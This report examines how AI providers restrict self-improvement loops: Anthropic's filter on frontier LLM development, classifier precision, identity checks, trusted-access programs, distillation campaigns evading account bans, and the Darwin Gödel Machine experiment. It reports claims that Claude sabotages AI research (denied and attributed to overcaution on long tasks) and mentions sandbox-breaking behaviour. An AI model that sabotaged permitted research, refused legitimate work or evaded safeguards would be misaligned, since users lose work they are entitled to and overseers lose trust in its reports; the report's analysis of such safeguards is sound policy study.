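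Anthropic kept the filter but stopped hiding it. Willison welcomed the change and said it would be much better to drop the category entirely. Unlike the original, the revised text in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated June 11, gives no estimate of how much traffic the visible filter affects and doesn't mention that recent models can accelerate their own development. It still includes the concern about speeding up other developers.

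### How the visible filter works

The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including requests, files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger the filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the target as a narrow set of tasks and adds writing kernels for "certain non-standard chips" to the system card's examples. A kernel is a small program that runs a basic calculation on a chip as fast as possible.

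The response to a flagged request depends on how the user accesses the model. In Anthropic's apps and in Claude Code, an Opus model answers the request, and the user sees a notice about the switch. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

By default, the API does not pass refused requests to another model. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the program receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and a label for the policy area, which is "frontier_llm" for AI development. Developers can ask Anthropic to pass refused requests to another model, which either Anthropic chooses or they choose from a permitted list. Once a conversation falls back, later requests generally go straight to the second model for about an hour.

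The API reports a refusal as a successful response, so a loop that checks only for errors will miss it. Left running overnight, such a loop might record an empty answer as a failed idea and move on to the next round. In Claude Code, the same loop would continue with a weaker model. For users who accept this fallback, the filter is thus more likely to slow the work than to stop it.

Anthropic also charges for requests that it refuses before writing any output if they fall under biology, frontier LLM development or extraction of the model's reasoning. It says that this disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it measures few false positives in these categories. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request containing 50,000 tokens of code would cost 50 cents. A hundred such refusals in a night would cost $50, before any discount for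 text that Anthropic's servers had stored from earlier requests. The refused requests also count against the user's rate limit.

### Which Claude models have the filter

Anthropic has extended the filter beyond Fable 5, though not to every later model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that Opus 5 has no fallback for frontier LLM development, while Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable's.

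| Model | Filter on frontier LLM development | What an app user sees when it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Yes, hidden for about the first two days | A notice and an answer from an Opus model |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | A notice and an answer from an Opus model |
| Opus 5 | No | Does not arise |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | A notice and an answer from Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.2 | Unclear, but Anthropic has limited the model's AI research abilities | Unclear |

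The developer guide also lists Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among the models whose classifiers can refuse a request, without specifying which categories apply to them.

The filter on Opus 5.5 can apparently trigger on standard tests. Anthropic ran that model's published benchmarks with its safeguards on, and when they intervened on frontier LLM tasks, Opus 5 completed those tasks instead. Anthropic thinks the safeguards probably lowered the scores. It did not publish the size of the loss on those tasks, which would be useful to someone whose self-improvement loop was blocked.

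Fable 5.2, the newest of these models, is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology, but gives no figure for AI development. The developer guide does not list Fable 5.2 among the models with classifiers, but the list may simply be out of date.

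A dispute later that month suggests Anthropic has also begun to use a different method. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who has a contract with Anthropic, claimed that Claude tries to sabotage AI research at every stage, and he built a tool to keep his work away from Claude. *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report from Soha, says Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic, denied that the company trains Claude to sabotage anything or degrades its answers about AI research while running the model. He said Anthropic had degraded answers this way only in Fable 5's first two days. He attributed the behaviour users described to excessive caution on long tasks.

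Arbus did confirm that Anthropic had limited Fable 5.2's abilities in AI research. He contrasted it with models such as Opus 5.5 whose training did not include this change, which implies that the limit is in Fable 5.2's weights.

If so, the limit differs from a filter because no classifier has to recognise a request, so there are no false alarms and no notices. The model is worse at certain work for everyone. Users don't have to wonder, as they did in June, whether Anthropic singled out their requests, but they also can't tell how much better the model would have been without the limit. For a self-improvement loop, this would mean weaker proposals in every round rather than an occasional refusal.

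Schirano's evidence is weak where it relies on Claude's own admissions. Drew Breunig, another founder quoted by Soha, points out that chatbots nearly always apologise when accused, even if they made the right choice. But he also thinks Anthropic has lost the trust of people who work at the leading edge of AI.

### Which loops would trigger it

Anthropic describes the filter by the subjects it covers and does not mention self-improvement loops, so finding out which loops it affects requires comparing those subjects with the requests each kind of loop sends.

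**Scaffold loops (A)** look like ordinary coding. The agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* rewrites its own tools and tries them on programming problems, none of which involves pretraining or chip design. Such loops are more likely to trigger a different classifier, which Anthropic uses to refuse requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer, because rivals could train on it. Scaffolds often include a field where the model writes its thoughts before it acts, and the developer guide lists such fields among the common causes of refusals. An agent that edits its own prompts could add one without its owner noticing. Since Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, the loop would get refusals until someone changed the prompt.

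**Training-code loops (B)** come closest to what the filter targets. Karpathy's *autoresearch* uses one ordinary graphics processor, so it involves neither distributed training nor chip design, but it does pretrain a small model to predict text. Whether the filter flags it depends on how much weight the classifier gives to scale, which Anthropic has not explained. A student's project would be closer to the target if it adapted the program to run on eight processors, and much further away if it trained a bird-recognition model instead.

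Scale is also an unreliable guide to what the user intends. If frontier labs try out ideas on small models first, as Karpathy expects, a serious competitor's experiment may look much the same as a hobbyist's. A classifier that ignores small models would miss such a competitor, and a classifier that flags them would hit the hobbyist. (Karpathy himself had joined Anthropic by the time of the launch. He praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".)

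**Distillation loops (C)** have their own filter. Anthropic says that for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the filter blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning but allows requests to explain a concept or review code. Lambert suggests that it targets reasoning because, he assumes, reasoning is much more useful than finished answers for training another model. A filter on single requests is poorly suited to loops that collect ordinary answers, because that kind of distillation shows only in the pattern across many requests.

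**Self-training loops (D)** on open-weight models are subject to the filter only if the user asks Claude to write the training code, in which case they resemble training-code loops.

A filter built to slow AI development therefore mostly affects users who are improving a language model's training, and even there the published examples describe work at a scale few hobbyists can afford. The filter has little effect on loops in which an agent improves itself.

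### Why a rare target produces many false alarms

Anthropic's original figure of 0.03% sounds reassuring, but it measures how often the limits would apply, not how often they would apply to the right people. The share of alarms that are correct, which statisticians call precision, depends on three quantities:

**precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)**

Here b is the base rate, the share of all requests that belong to the target group. The detection rate, r, is the share of those requests that the classifier flags, and f is the share of other requests that it flags by mistake.

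As a made-up example, suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are for real frontier development. If the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags 900 requests correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. Only about 8% of the requests it flags are then for frontier development, even though it is right about 99.9% of the innocent ones.

Now suppose the provider flags exactly 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic estimated, which produces 3,000 alarms a day. If the classifier still catches 900 of the real cases, the other 2,100 alarms are mistakes and precision is 30%. Depending on the base rate, anywhere from almost none to almost all of the alarms could be correct at the same 0.03% flag rate.

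False alarms also fall unevenly on users, since researchers who train language models may trigger this filter often, while few people who ask for recipes ever will. If machine-learning developers send 1% of the traffic in the example and receive all 2,100 false alarms, the filter stops about 2% of their innocent requests. If the alarms were independent, a loop that sent 100 requests in a night would then have a nearly 90% chance of hitting at least one.

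The blocked requests probably wouldn't be spread evenly across users. A loop gives the model much the same file in every round, and the classifier checks everything the model reads. A single passage in one user's code might therefore make nearly every round fail, while another user's loop runs for weeks without trouble.

Making a safeguard visible makes the problem worse. Anthropic explained in June that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to make it robust, whereas it could target a hidden one more narrowly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users can learn from every visible downgrade what does and does not trigger the classifier, so the provider has to compensate by flagging a much wider range of requests.

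He still prefers the visible version, even if it triggers ten times as often. In the example, that would mean 30,000 alarms a day. At most 1,000 of them could be correct, so at least 97% would be mistakes. Each time, the user would get an answer from Opus instead of the best model.

The Anthropic spokesperson who apologised also warned of more false positives, and the company wrote in the system card that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported an early example from the biology filter, in which the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade.

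By September, Anthropic counted frontier LLM development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. That is good news for the average user, but it doesn't show how well the filter works for researchers. A false-positive rate usually means f, the share of innocent requests that the filter flags. As the example shows, f can be very low even when most flagged requests are innocent. Judging the filter requires its precision, which is the share of flagged requests that it was right to flag, and preferably its false-positive rate among machine learning professionals. Anthropic has given neither figure in its guidance to users.

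### The dispute over safety and competition

Anthropic's main reason for the filter is that Claude might speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. The company says it is still uncertain how severe this risk is.

Jeremy Howard replied that the lab with the best model should restrict itself rather than everyone else. This objection is strong if the danger lies in the overall pace of AI development, but weaker if it lies in who develops the technology. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, slowing only them would lengthen its lead, which could reduce risk even though frontier development continues. That defence requires outsiders to accept Anthropic's judgement of its own care, and it fails if the rivals can get similar help from another company's model.

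Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's own researchers, and it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz finds it odd that a model could be too weak to count as a research risk inside Anthropic yet strong enough that outsiders must not use it for research. The two positions are compatible, because a tool can save a rival months of work without doubling anyone's pace. But if both hold, the filter guards against a moderate acceleration, and a hobbyist's loop seems unlikely to contribute much to that.

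Anthropic's second reason was that building a competing model with Claude already breached its terms, and automated enforcement avoids helping the people most willing to breach them. Mowshowitz reports that the company mainly had foreign adversaries in mind, against whom contract terms and account bans achieve almost nothing. This seems a good reason to have some technical barrier, but not a reason to apply it equally to a foreign laboratory and to a university department whose identity Anthropic could check.

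Anthropic makes that distinction in its programs for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but it has no such program for AI research. Safety researchers have particular reason to want one, because studying how dangerous behaviour arises during pretraining requires a pretraining pipeline, and a classifier that goes by subject matter may not distinguish this work from a competitor's.

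The third reason, that a hidden filter can be narrower than a visible one, is correct, but the objection is that secrecy harms far more people than the filter affects. Lambert wrote that a model which "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Mowshowitz argued that if the filter triggers on 0.03% of queries but users worry about 3%, the worry does more damage than the filter.

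If the provider may weaken some answers without notice, someone whose loop stops improving cannot tell from the results whether the ideas have run out or the model has become worse. Critics cited by Understanding AI worried that researchers would no longer be able to benchmark the model properly, for the same reason.

The system card also assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. Mowshowitz noticed the tension between that concern and the hidden version, a policy of quietly giving such companies worse help. The comparison is limited because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, if inconspicuously, and expected Claude to remain helpful in every other respect. Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways that users cannot see.

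#### Whether the motive was commercial

Dean Ball, who previously advised the White House on AI policy, called the original version "secret sabotage". He thought it gave support to people who claim that AI companies invoke safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Lambert called it market entrenchment. According to Goldman, Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock-market listing just over a week earlier.

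Anthropic's wording gives these critics some support. The system card's table of contents lists the original limits as "competitive use safeguards". The developer guide defines the "frontier_llm" category as requests that could help with the development of competing AI models, which the commercial terms restrict. The definition does not mention safety. The lack of a program for vetted researchers also supports their view, because a company worried only about careless developers would have reason to exempt careful ones.

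The filter's scope fits both a concern about powerful new models and a wish to protect sales, so it cannot show which motive Anthropic had. The filter concentrates on large-scale training and chips, which matter for building powerful new models but are also the most valuable parts of Anthropic's business. It does not cover using Claude to build rival coding agents, which compete directly with Claude Code and need no pretraining. A company that wanted only to protect its sales would presumably try to stop that too.

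Mowshowitz thinks the question matters less than the critics suppose, because a company may legitimately refuse to help its competitors whatever it believes about safety. This addresses the complaint that Anthropic had no right to restrict its product, but not Ball's complaint about presentation. If a company describes a partly commercial restriction as a safety measure, people may be less willing to believe what it says about cyberattacks or bioweapons.

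Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected more broadly that concentrating these abilities in one company slows science. He joked that Claude would now refuse to help with AI for cancer. The published scope of the AI filter does not include medical models, but Fable 5's biology filter covers drug and molecular design, so a cancer researcher could easily get a refusal because of that filter instead.

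Lambert had asked why Anthropic did not use a visible classifier for AI research, as it did for biology. When the company switched to one, he credited it for acting quickly but said the change had not fully repaired the broken trust. Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly solved. He pointed out that nobody had offered the public an unrestricted Mythos, so the realistic alternative to a filtered Fable was to use Opus for everything.

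### What safety frameworks require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached this threshold, so the threshold was not its reason for adopting the filter. It based that conclusion on two grounds, that the model could not replace its staff and that the pace of work had not doubled. Both concern work inside the company, not what outside customers might achieve with the model.

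The concern about outsiders comes from a separate document, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In September, Anthropic again found the research risk low in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but it kept the filter. In biology, it likewise judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons but still restricted Fable 5's help with advanced biology. Mowshowitz calls this "mitigation by vibes". He thinks that Anthropic has chosen its safeguards well so far, but that outsiders have to trust it to keep doing so.

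Hobbyists and academics therefore face a restriction with no published trigger. Anthropic could widen the filter, move it into training or abandon it without changing its assessment of the threshold.

We did not check whether OpenAI, Google or other providers filter requests about AI development, or whether their safety frameworks call for limits on outside users or only on internal use. Anthropic's filter is therefore evidence that a provider can filter such requests, but not that providers generally do.

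## Identity checks and account bans

A request filter screens the text of a request, so it treats a student and a rival laboratory the same if they send the same code. An identity check can tell them apart, and it can also keep a banned user from returning under a new account. OpenAI and Anthropic both check some users' identities and give wider access to people who pass a stricter review.

### The ordinary checks

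OpenAI introduced its identity check in April 2025. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reported that the company described it as a way to unlock its most advanced models and reduce unsafe use of the API. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently requires a physical identity document issued by a government on the company's list, and sometimes a selfie. A business may also have to supply its registration documents and tax number. The check also applies to people working alone, and each person can verify only one account or organisation.

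OpenAI says only that it may require verification for certain products, features, models or programs. GPT-5 apparently required it. In the forum thread *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer describes uploading an ID, taking a selfie and seeing a message that the check succeeded. The settings page then showed "Identity rejected", with no way to try again.

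Anthropic started asking some users for ID in April 2026, and TechRadar reported that people worried about what would happen to their data. *Identity verification on Claude*, published by Anthropic, says users may be asked for ID when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. They photograph a government ID and may also have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic says it never trains models on the data and uses it only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations.

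Anthropic allows several attempts at its identity check and then offers a help form. OpenAI's staff cannot override or explain a result, and some users get no second attempt. In the thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a user whose documents had failed was told that support could not reset the check, but that the user would keep the models already available and that some advanced models might later open to everyone. A rejected hobbyist can therefore continue a self-improvement loop at OpenAI, but perhaps with an older model.

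### Trusted-access programs

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second set of checks for people whose legitimate work triggers the safety filters. OpenAI's cybersecurity program is called Daybreak. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program.

| Program | What the applicant must provide | What approval opens | Can an individual apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | For individuals: an ID check, a paid plan and a hardware security key; OpenAI also weighs the intended use | Fewer cybersecurity refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol | Yes, from age 18 |
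| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | A review of the organisation and its security work | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and some specialised cybersecurity models | No, apart from a few exceptions |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Proof of identity, a description of the work and a statement about security controls | Fewer cybersecurity blocks, and access to Mythos models | Yes, for the lowest of three tiers |
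| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Evidence of professional work in the life sciences | Mythos models with looser biology safeguards | Researchers can apply |

Individual applicants get less from OpenAI than from Anthropic. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for anyone with only Daybreak Blue, while Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, includes its most capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists independent researchers and bug bounty hunters (people who find software flaws for rewards) as eligible applicants.

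The security requirements are heavy for someone working alone. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported a deadline of September 1, 2026, for individual members to start using a physical key, and OpenAI later gave the date as October 1. A member who switches off the extra security can lose access and must then reapply. At Anthropic, members with Defense Access must stop using API keys by December 15, 2026, and until then their keys expire every seven days. Unattended programs usually identify themselves with an API key, so an approved researcher would have to change how an overnight loop logs in.

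These rules have a sensible purpose. A stolen account with weaker safeguards is more dangerous than a stolen ordinary account, and a hobbyist's laptop is probably easier to break into than a bank's network. But an organisation can hand the work of complying to its IT department, which a hobbyist doesn't have.

### Who is left out

Age limits exclude some hobbyists. OpenAI refuses Daybreak to anyone whose ID shows that they are under 18. Anthropic's consumer terms require account holders to be at least 18, and Google's Gemini API terms require developers to be adults. A 16-year-old can still download an open-weight model without meeting any of these conditions.

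Location excludes many more people. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it supports API access and warns that it may block or suspend accounts used anywhere else. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. Governments also influence who is eligible. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only a set of American organisations could use it, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company was coordinating with the US government to admit others. Anthropic's reviewers consider an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access.

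People without an institution have less access to Anthropic's discounts and credits for researchers. Anthropic says its discounted team plan for scientists requires a principal investigator (the head of a research group) at an academic or nonprofit institution, who can then add members of the lab. A doctoral student can therefore join through a supervisor, but a retired engineer with the same project cannot. Any researcher may apply to Anthropic's separate AI for Science program, which gives up to $50,000 in credits per project, but Anthropic counts affiliation with a research institution toward an application's scientific merit.

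Mistakes exclude a few people who meet every rule. OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected. It apologised and told the owners to reapply under the current requirements, without guaranteeing approval. Neither this episode nor the forum complaints show how often legitimate users fail the checks, since people who pass easily have little reason to write about it.

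### Who the user is and what the work is for

A passport shows a provider who holds an account, but not what code the account will send. A hobbyist who runs a self-improvement loop under their own name and pays by credit card passes every ordinary identity check.

Purpose also matters in the trusted-access programs. OpenAI considers intended use alongside identity, and its form for enterprises includes a section on how the applicant plans to use the access. Anthropic requires applicants to describe their security work, and by default members must let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Automated systems raise alerts, which people review, and Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw access.

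None of these programs vets users for AI research. The looser safeguards on Mythos 5.2 are mainly for biology and cybersecurity, as Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. When Anthropic launched the life-sciences program, it said that all other safeguards would stay in place, which presumably includes the filter on frontier AI development. Anthropic lists computer science among the fields covered by the AI for Science program, but that program supplies credits, not access to unreleased models. A verified professor who wants help with a pretraining pipeline therefore has no program to apply to, even though Anthropic will consider letting a verified security team use Claude to test attacks on software.

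A program for AI research would be harder to run than one for cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, a reviewer can ask whether the applicant owns the system under test or has its owner's permission, which separates most defenders from most attackers. Asking about ownership wouldn't separate safety researchers from competitors, because a competitor also owns the model it is training. Their methods don't differ much either, since both may need the same pretraining software.

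A reviewer could still ask how much computing power the project uses, who funds it and whether the applicant plans to release the trained model. A university group that trains small models with a public grant could answer easily. But a loop makes the answers less reliable because the agent chooses many of the experiments itself. Its owner might sincerely describe a project to improve a coding tool, then find the next morning that the agent had started rewriting a training program. Anthropic would have to approve a range of possible work or keep monitoring the work, as it does in cybersecurity.

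#### The ownership rule of September 2025

Anthropic also restricts access based on who owns an organisation, regardless of the individual user or project. In September 2025, it barred organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those organisations operate. Before then, a Chinese company could have set up a subsidiary in Singapore and signed up from there. Anthropic argued that such subsidiaries could be forced to share data with their governments, and that their parent companies could use Claude to advance their own AI development, including through distillation.

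The rule uses ownership to infer the purpose of the work. That may be reasonable for a subsidiary of a large AI company, but it also excludes a majority-owned firm that makes accounting software. The rule barely affects hobbyists, because they have no shareholders. A Chinese doctoral student at a European university would not be covered either, although the same student could not use Claude while home in China for the holidays.

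### Distillation campaigns as a test of account bans

Large-scale distillation has been the hardest test of account enforcement. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China, so the laboratories should not have been able to use its service from there.

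| Laboratory | Exchanges | When Anthropic detected the campaign | How Anthropic connected it to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Not stated | Traced accounts to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million, through hundreds of accounts | Not stated | Matched data about requests to public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | During the campaign, before MiniMax released the model it was training | Data about requests and infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public plans |

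Anthropic identified the people responsible, but only after they had collected a great deal of material. It did so by comparing traffic and outside records, not by checking documents when somebody opened an account. Bans did little to stop the campaigns, because new accounts replaced the closed ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic gives no total for the accounts it closed and doesn't claim that the distillation has ended.

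All of this is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a reason to emphasise the danger because it used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories had responded publicly by the time its article was published. Fortune (2026) questioned where wrongful copying ends and normal industry practice begins, which cannot be determined from the number of exchanges. The announcement also omits the campaigns' dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ownership rule made them harder.

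Google and OpenAI have made similar accusations with less detail. In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. That same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that people linked to DeepSeek were working on ways around its access restrictions. OpenAI had reportedly blocked accounts it suspected of distilling for DeepSeek as early as 2024. If both claims about DeepSeek are right, the 2024 bans did not stop the attempts.

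### A single user with a single account

These campaigns sent 16 million requests from 24,000 accounts before anyone stopped them, so a single hobbyist's account seems unlikely to attract attention. That doesn't necessarily mean providers can't stop hobbyists.

The average fraudulent account was not very busy. The 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each over the whole of the campaigns. An overnight run of *autoresearch* gets through about 100 experiments. If each one takes seven exchanges with the model (a guess, since some agents need many more), a hobbyist sends 700 in a night. Some fraudulent accounts were much busier than average, since Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges. But a limit low enough to catch the average fraudulent account would also catch many hobbyists on their first night.

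Anthropic looked for connections between accounts, such as shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. This is the most effective method against a laboratory, but it is nearly useless for finding a hobbyist's loop unless the provider also examines what the requests contain, because a lone user has no partners to be connected to.

Once a provider notices them, hobbyists are more vulnerable than laboratories with many accounts. If the provider closes half of all suspicious accounts at random, a laboratory with thousands of accounts keeps about half its capacity and can start replacing the rest, while a hobbyist with one account has an even chance of losing access altogether. OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person makes it difficult for someone with only one passport to return, and most hobbyists wouldn't commit fraud to continue an experiment. In the formula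 given earlier, the detection rate d is probably low for small users, but a ban is much more likely to keep them off that service. Whether the ban stops the loop still depends on s, the share of blocked loops that continue elsewhere.

Measures against distillation can also affect small users without a ban. Since the release of Fable 5.1, new API accounts have been unable to edit Claude's earlier messages in a conversation while keeping the record of its thinking, because distillers had used this feature to extract that thinking. Existing accounts still have the feature for now, but Anthropic plans to remove it for everyone in future models. The company expects the change to break software built by a small number of customers, which might include scaffolds that edit old messages to save tokens.

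If Anthropic finds repeated violations, it may close an account even after the owner has passed the identity check. The owner can then appeal. The ID makes an honest user's appeal more credible, but it also lets the provider know exactly whom it has banned.

### Clouds and resellers

Many people get access to a model through a company other than its developer. They rent Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or use a coding tool whose maker pays for the model. That company then knows who the customer is, even though the developer sets the rules.

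To join Anthropic's cybersecurity program, a cloud company's customer must open an Anthropic account, link it to their cloud account and run a command that proves they control the cloud account. On Google's Agent Platform, the customer must also accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, does not yet support human review of automated alerts, so Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers already exempt from its data-retention rules.

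When people use a model through a coding tool, a second company is involved. According to documentation from the code editor Cursor, reproduced in Tech Dev Notes (2026), Cursor helps its enterprise customers apply to Anthropic's program but is not a party to the resulting agreement. Anthropic decides who qualifies, and Cursor enables access. If a user breaks the rules, each company may have only part of the evidence.

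OpenAI has faced the same difficulty. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports limits on access through outside platforms, where OpenAI has less direct knowledge of who is using the model and why. Daybreak now forbids approved customers from passing their access on to their own customers. Anthropic is a little less strict and lets an approved security firm apply to use Claude on a client's code, as long as the client receives only finished work and never sends a prompt. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that let a firm's customers use the model themselves.

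Help Net Security reports that enterprise customers who have not joined the verification program can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code for flaws. Anthropic has less need to check who these customers are because the tool limits what they can do with the model. This approach would work poorly for self-improvement loops, because their users need the freedom to change the task.

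For ordinary models the split matters less, since most loops need no special approval, but it does affect bans. If Anthropic finds a suspicious loop in traffic from a coding tool, it may have to ask the tool's maker to identify the user and close the account. A hobbyist who loses a direct account might still reach the same model through another seller, unless the companies share information. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators of distillation to other laboratories and cloud providers, but it doesn't say that it shares the names of banned individuals.

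### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Identity checks by model providers cannot cover someone who trains an open-weight model on rented hardware. But the company renting out the hardware could check its customers, and two proposals from 2023 and 2024 would have required this.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that sell large amounts of computing power to verify their customers, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Banks already have similar duties to verify clients and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over export controls on chips, because a seller can cut off rented computing power at any time but cannot recall a chip it has shipped. They wanted the rules to apply only above a threshold that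 would capture frontier development, exempt everybody else, and be adjusted as technology changed.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and collect details such as address, means of payment and internet address. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity requirement applied to rentals of any size, so it would have covered a student in Brazil who rented one graphics processor for an evening. It would also have affected American customers, because companies would have had to ask everyone where they were from to identify the foreign ones.

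In January 2025, before the rule was final, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind its reporting requirement, which was the part that dealt specifically with AI. The identity checks rested mainly on a January 2021 order that he left in force, so the department could still finalize them.

The government would have learned almost nothing about hobbyists' loops from even the full version. The 2023 order provisionally set the threshold for a large model at 10²⁶ calculations. A modern graphics processor performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second at best, so a night of 100 five-minute training runs uses at most 3 × 10¹⁹. A hobbyist would need more than three million such nights, or about 9,000 years, to reach the threshold. The cloud company would know a student's name and address but would have no duty to report the loop. If the student owned the graphics processor, no cloud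 company would be involved.

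## Experiments with loops on closed and open-weight models

A student who runs a self-improvement loop on their own graphics processor may still rely on a provider's closed model to propose the changes. If a downloaded model can propose them instead, the student doesn't need a provider.

Published experiments support three different claims. A loop *runs* on a model if the model returns working changes often enough for the process to continue. It *improves* if the final version beats the starting version on a fair test. An open-weight model *matches* a closed one if the same loop, with the same start and budget, reaches about the same final score with both. Only a match would show that a user blocked from a closed model loses nothing by switching to an open-weight one, and this claim has the least evidence.

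### Two loops built on closed models

The best-known coding loops of 2025 were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a bug report, edits the code, and passes if hidden tests then succeed. A second benchmark, Polyglot, contains exercises in several programming languages. Most of the exercises require changes to only one file.

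Zhang and colleagues started the Darwin Gödel Machine with a deliberately simple agent. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the self-editing and solved the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini solved the Polyglot exercises. The loop produced 80 new agents, one per round, in five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** Each agent in the archive gets a weight, w = s × h, and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. Here s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))), where α is the share of tasks the agent solves, and h = 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code.
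2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate closed model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then writes a plan for one general improvement.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent receives the plan as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code.
4. **Test the result.** The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest candidates go on to a total of 200.
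5. **Archive it.** A working agent stays in the archive even if it scores below its parent.

Under this formula, an agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. With four working offspring, its weight falls to 0.1, which is still about twice the weight of an agent that solves 20% of them and has no offspring.

After 80 rounds, the SWE-bench score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the score on the full Polyglot benchmark had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had started attempting a task several times before picking the best answer. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores for these tests come from a 50-task subset.

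| Version of the loop | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full loop | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent wrote every edit, the loop still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 when agents edited themselves. Most of the improvement therefore came from a capable model repeatedly proposing and testing changes, and a smaller part from agents becoming better at editing themselves. Three repeats on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result there wasn't due to chance. Repeating the SWE-bench run would have been harder because one run took about two weeks.

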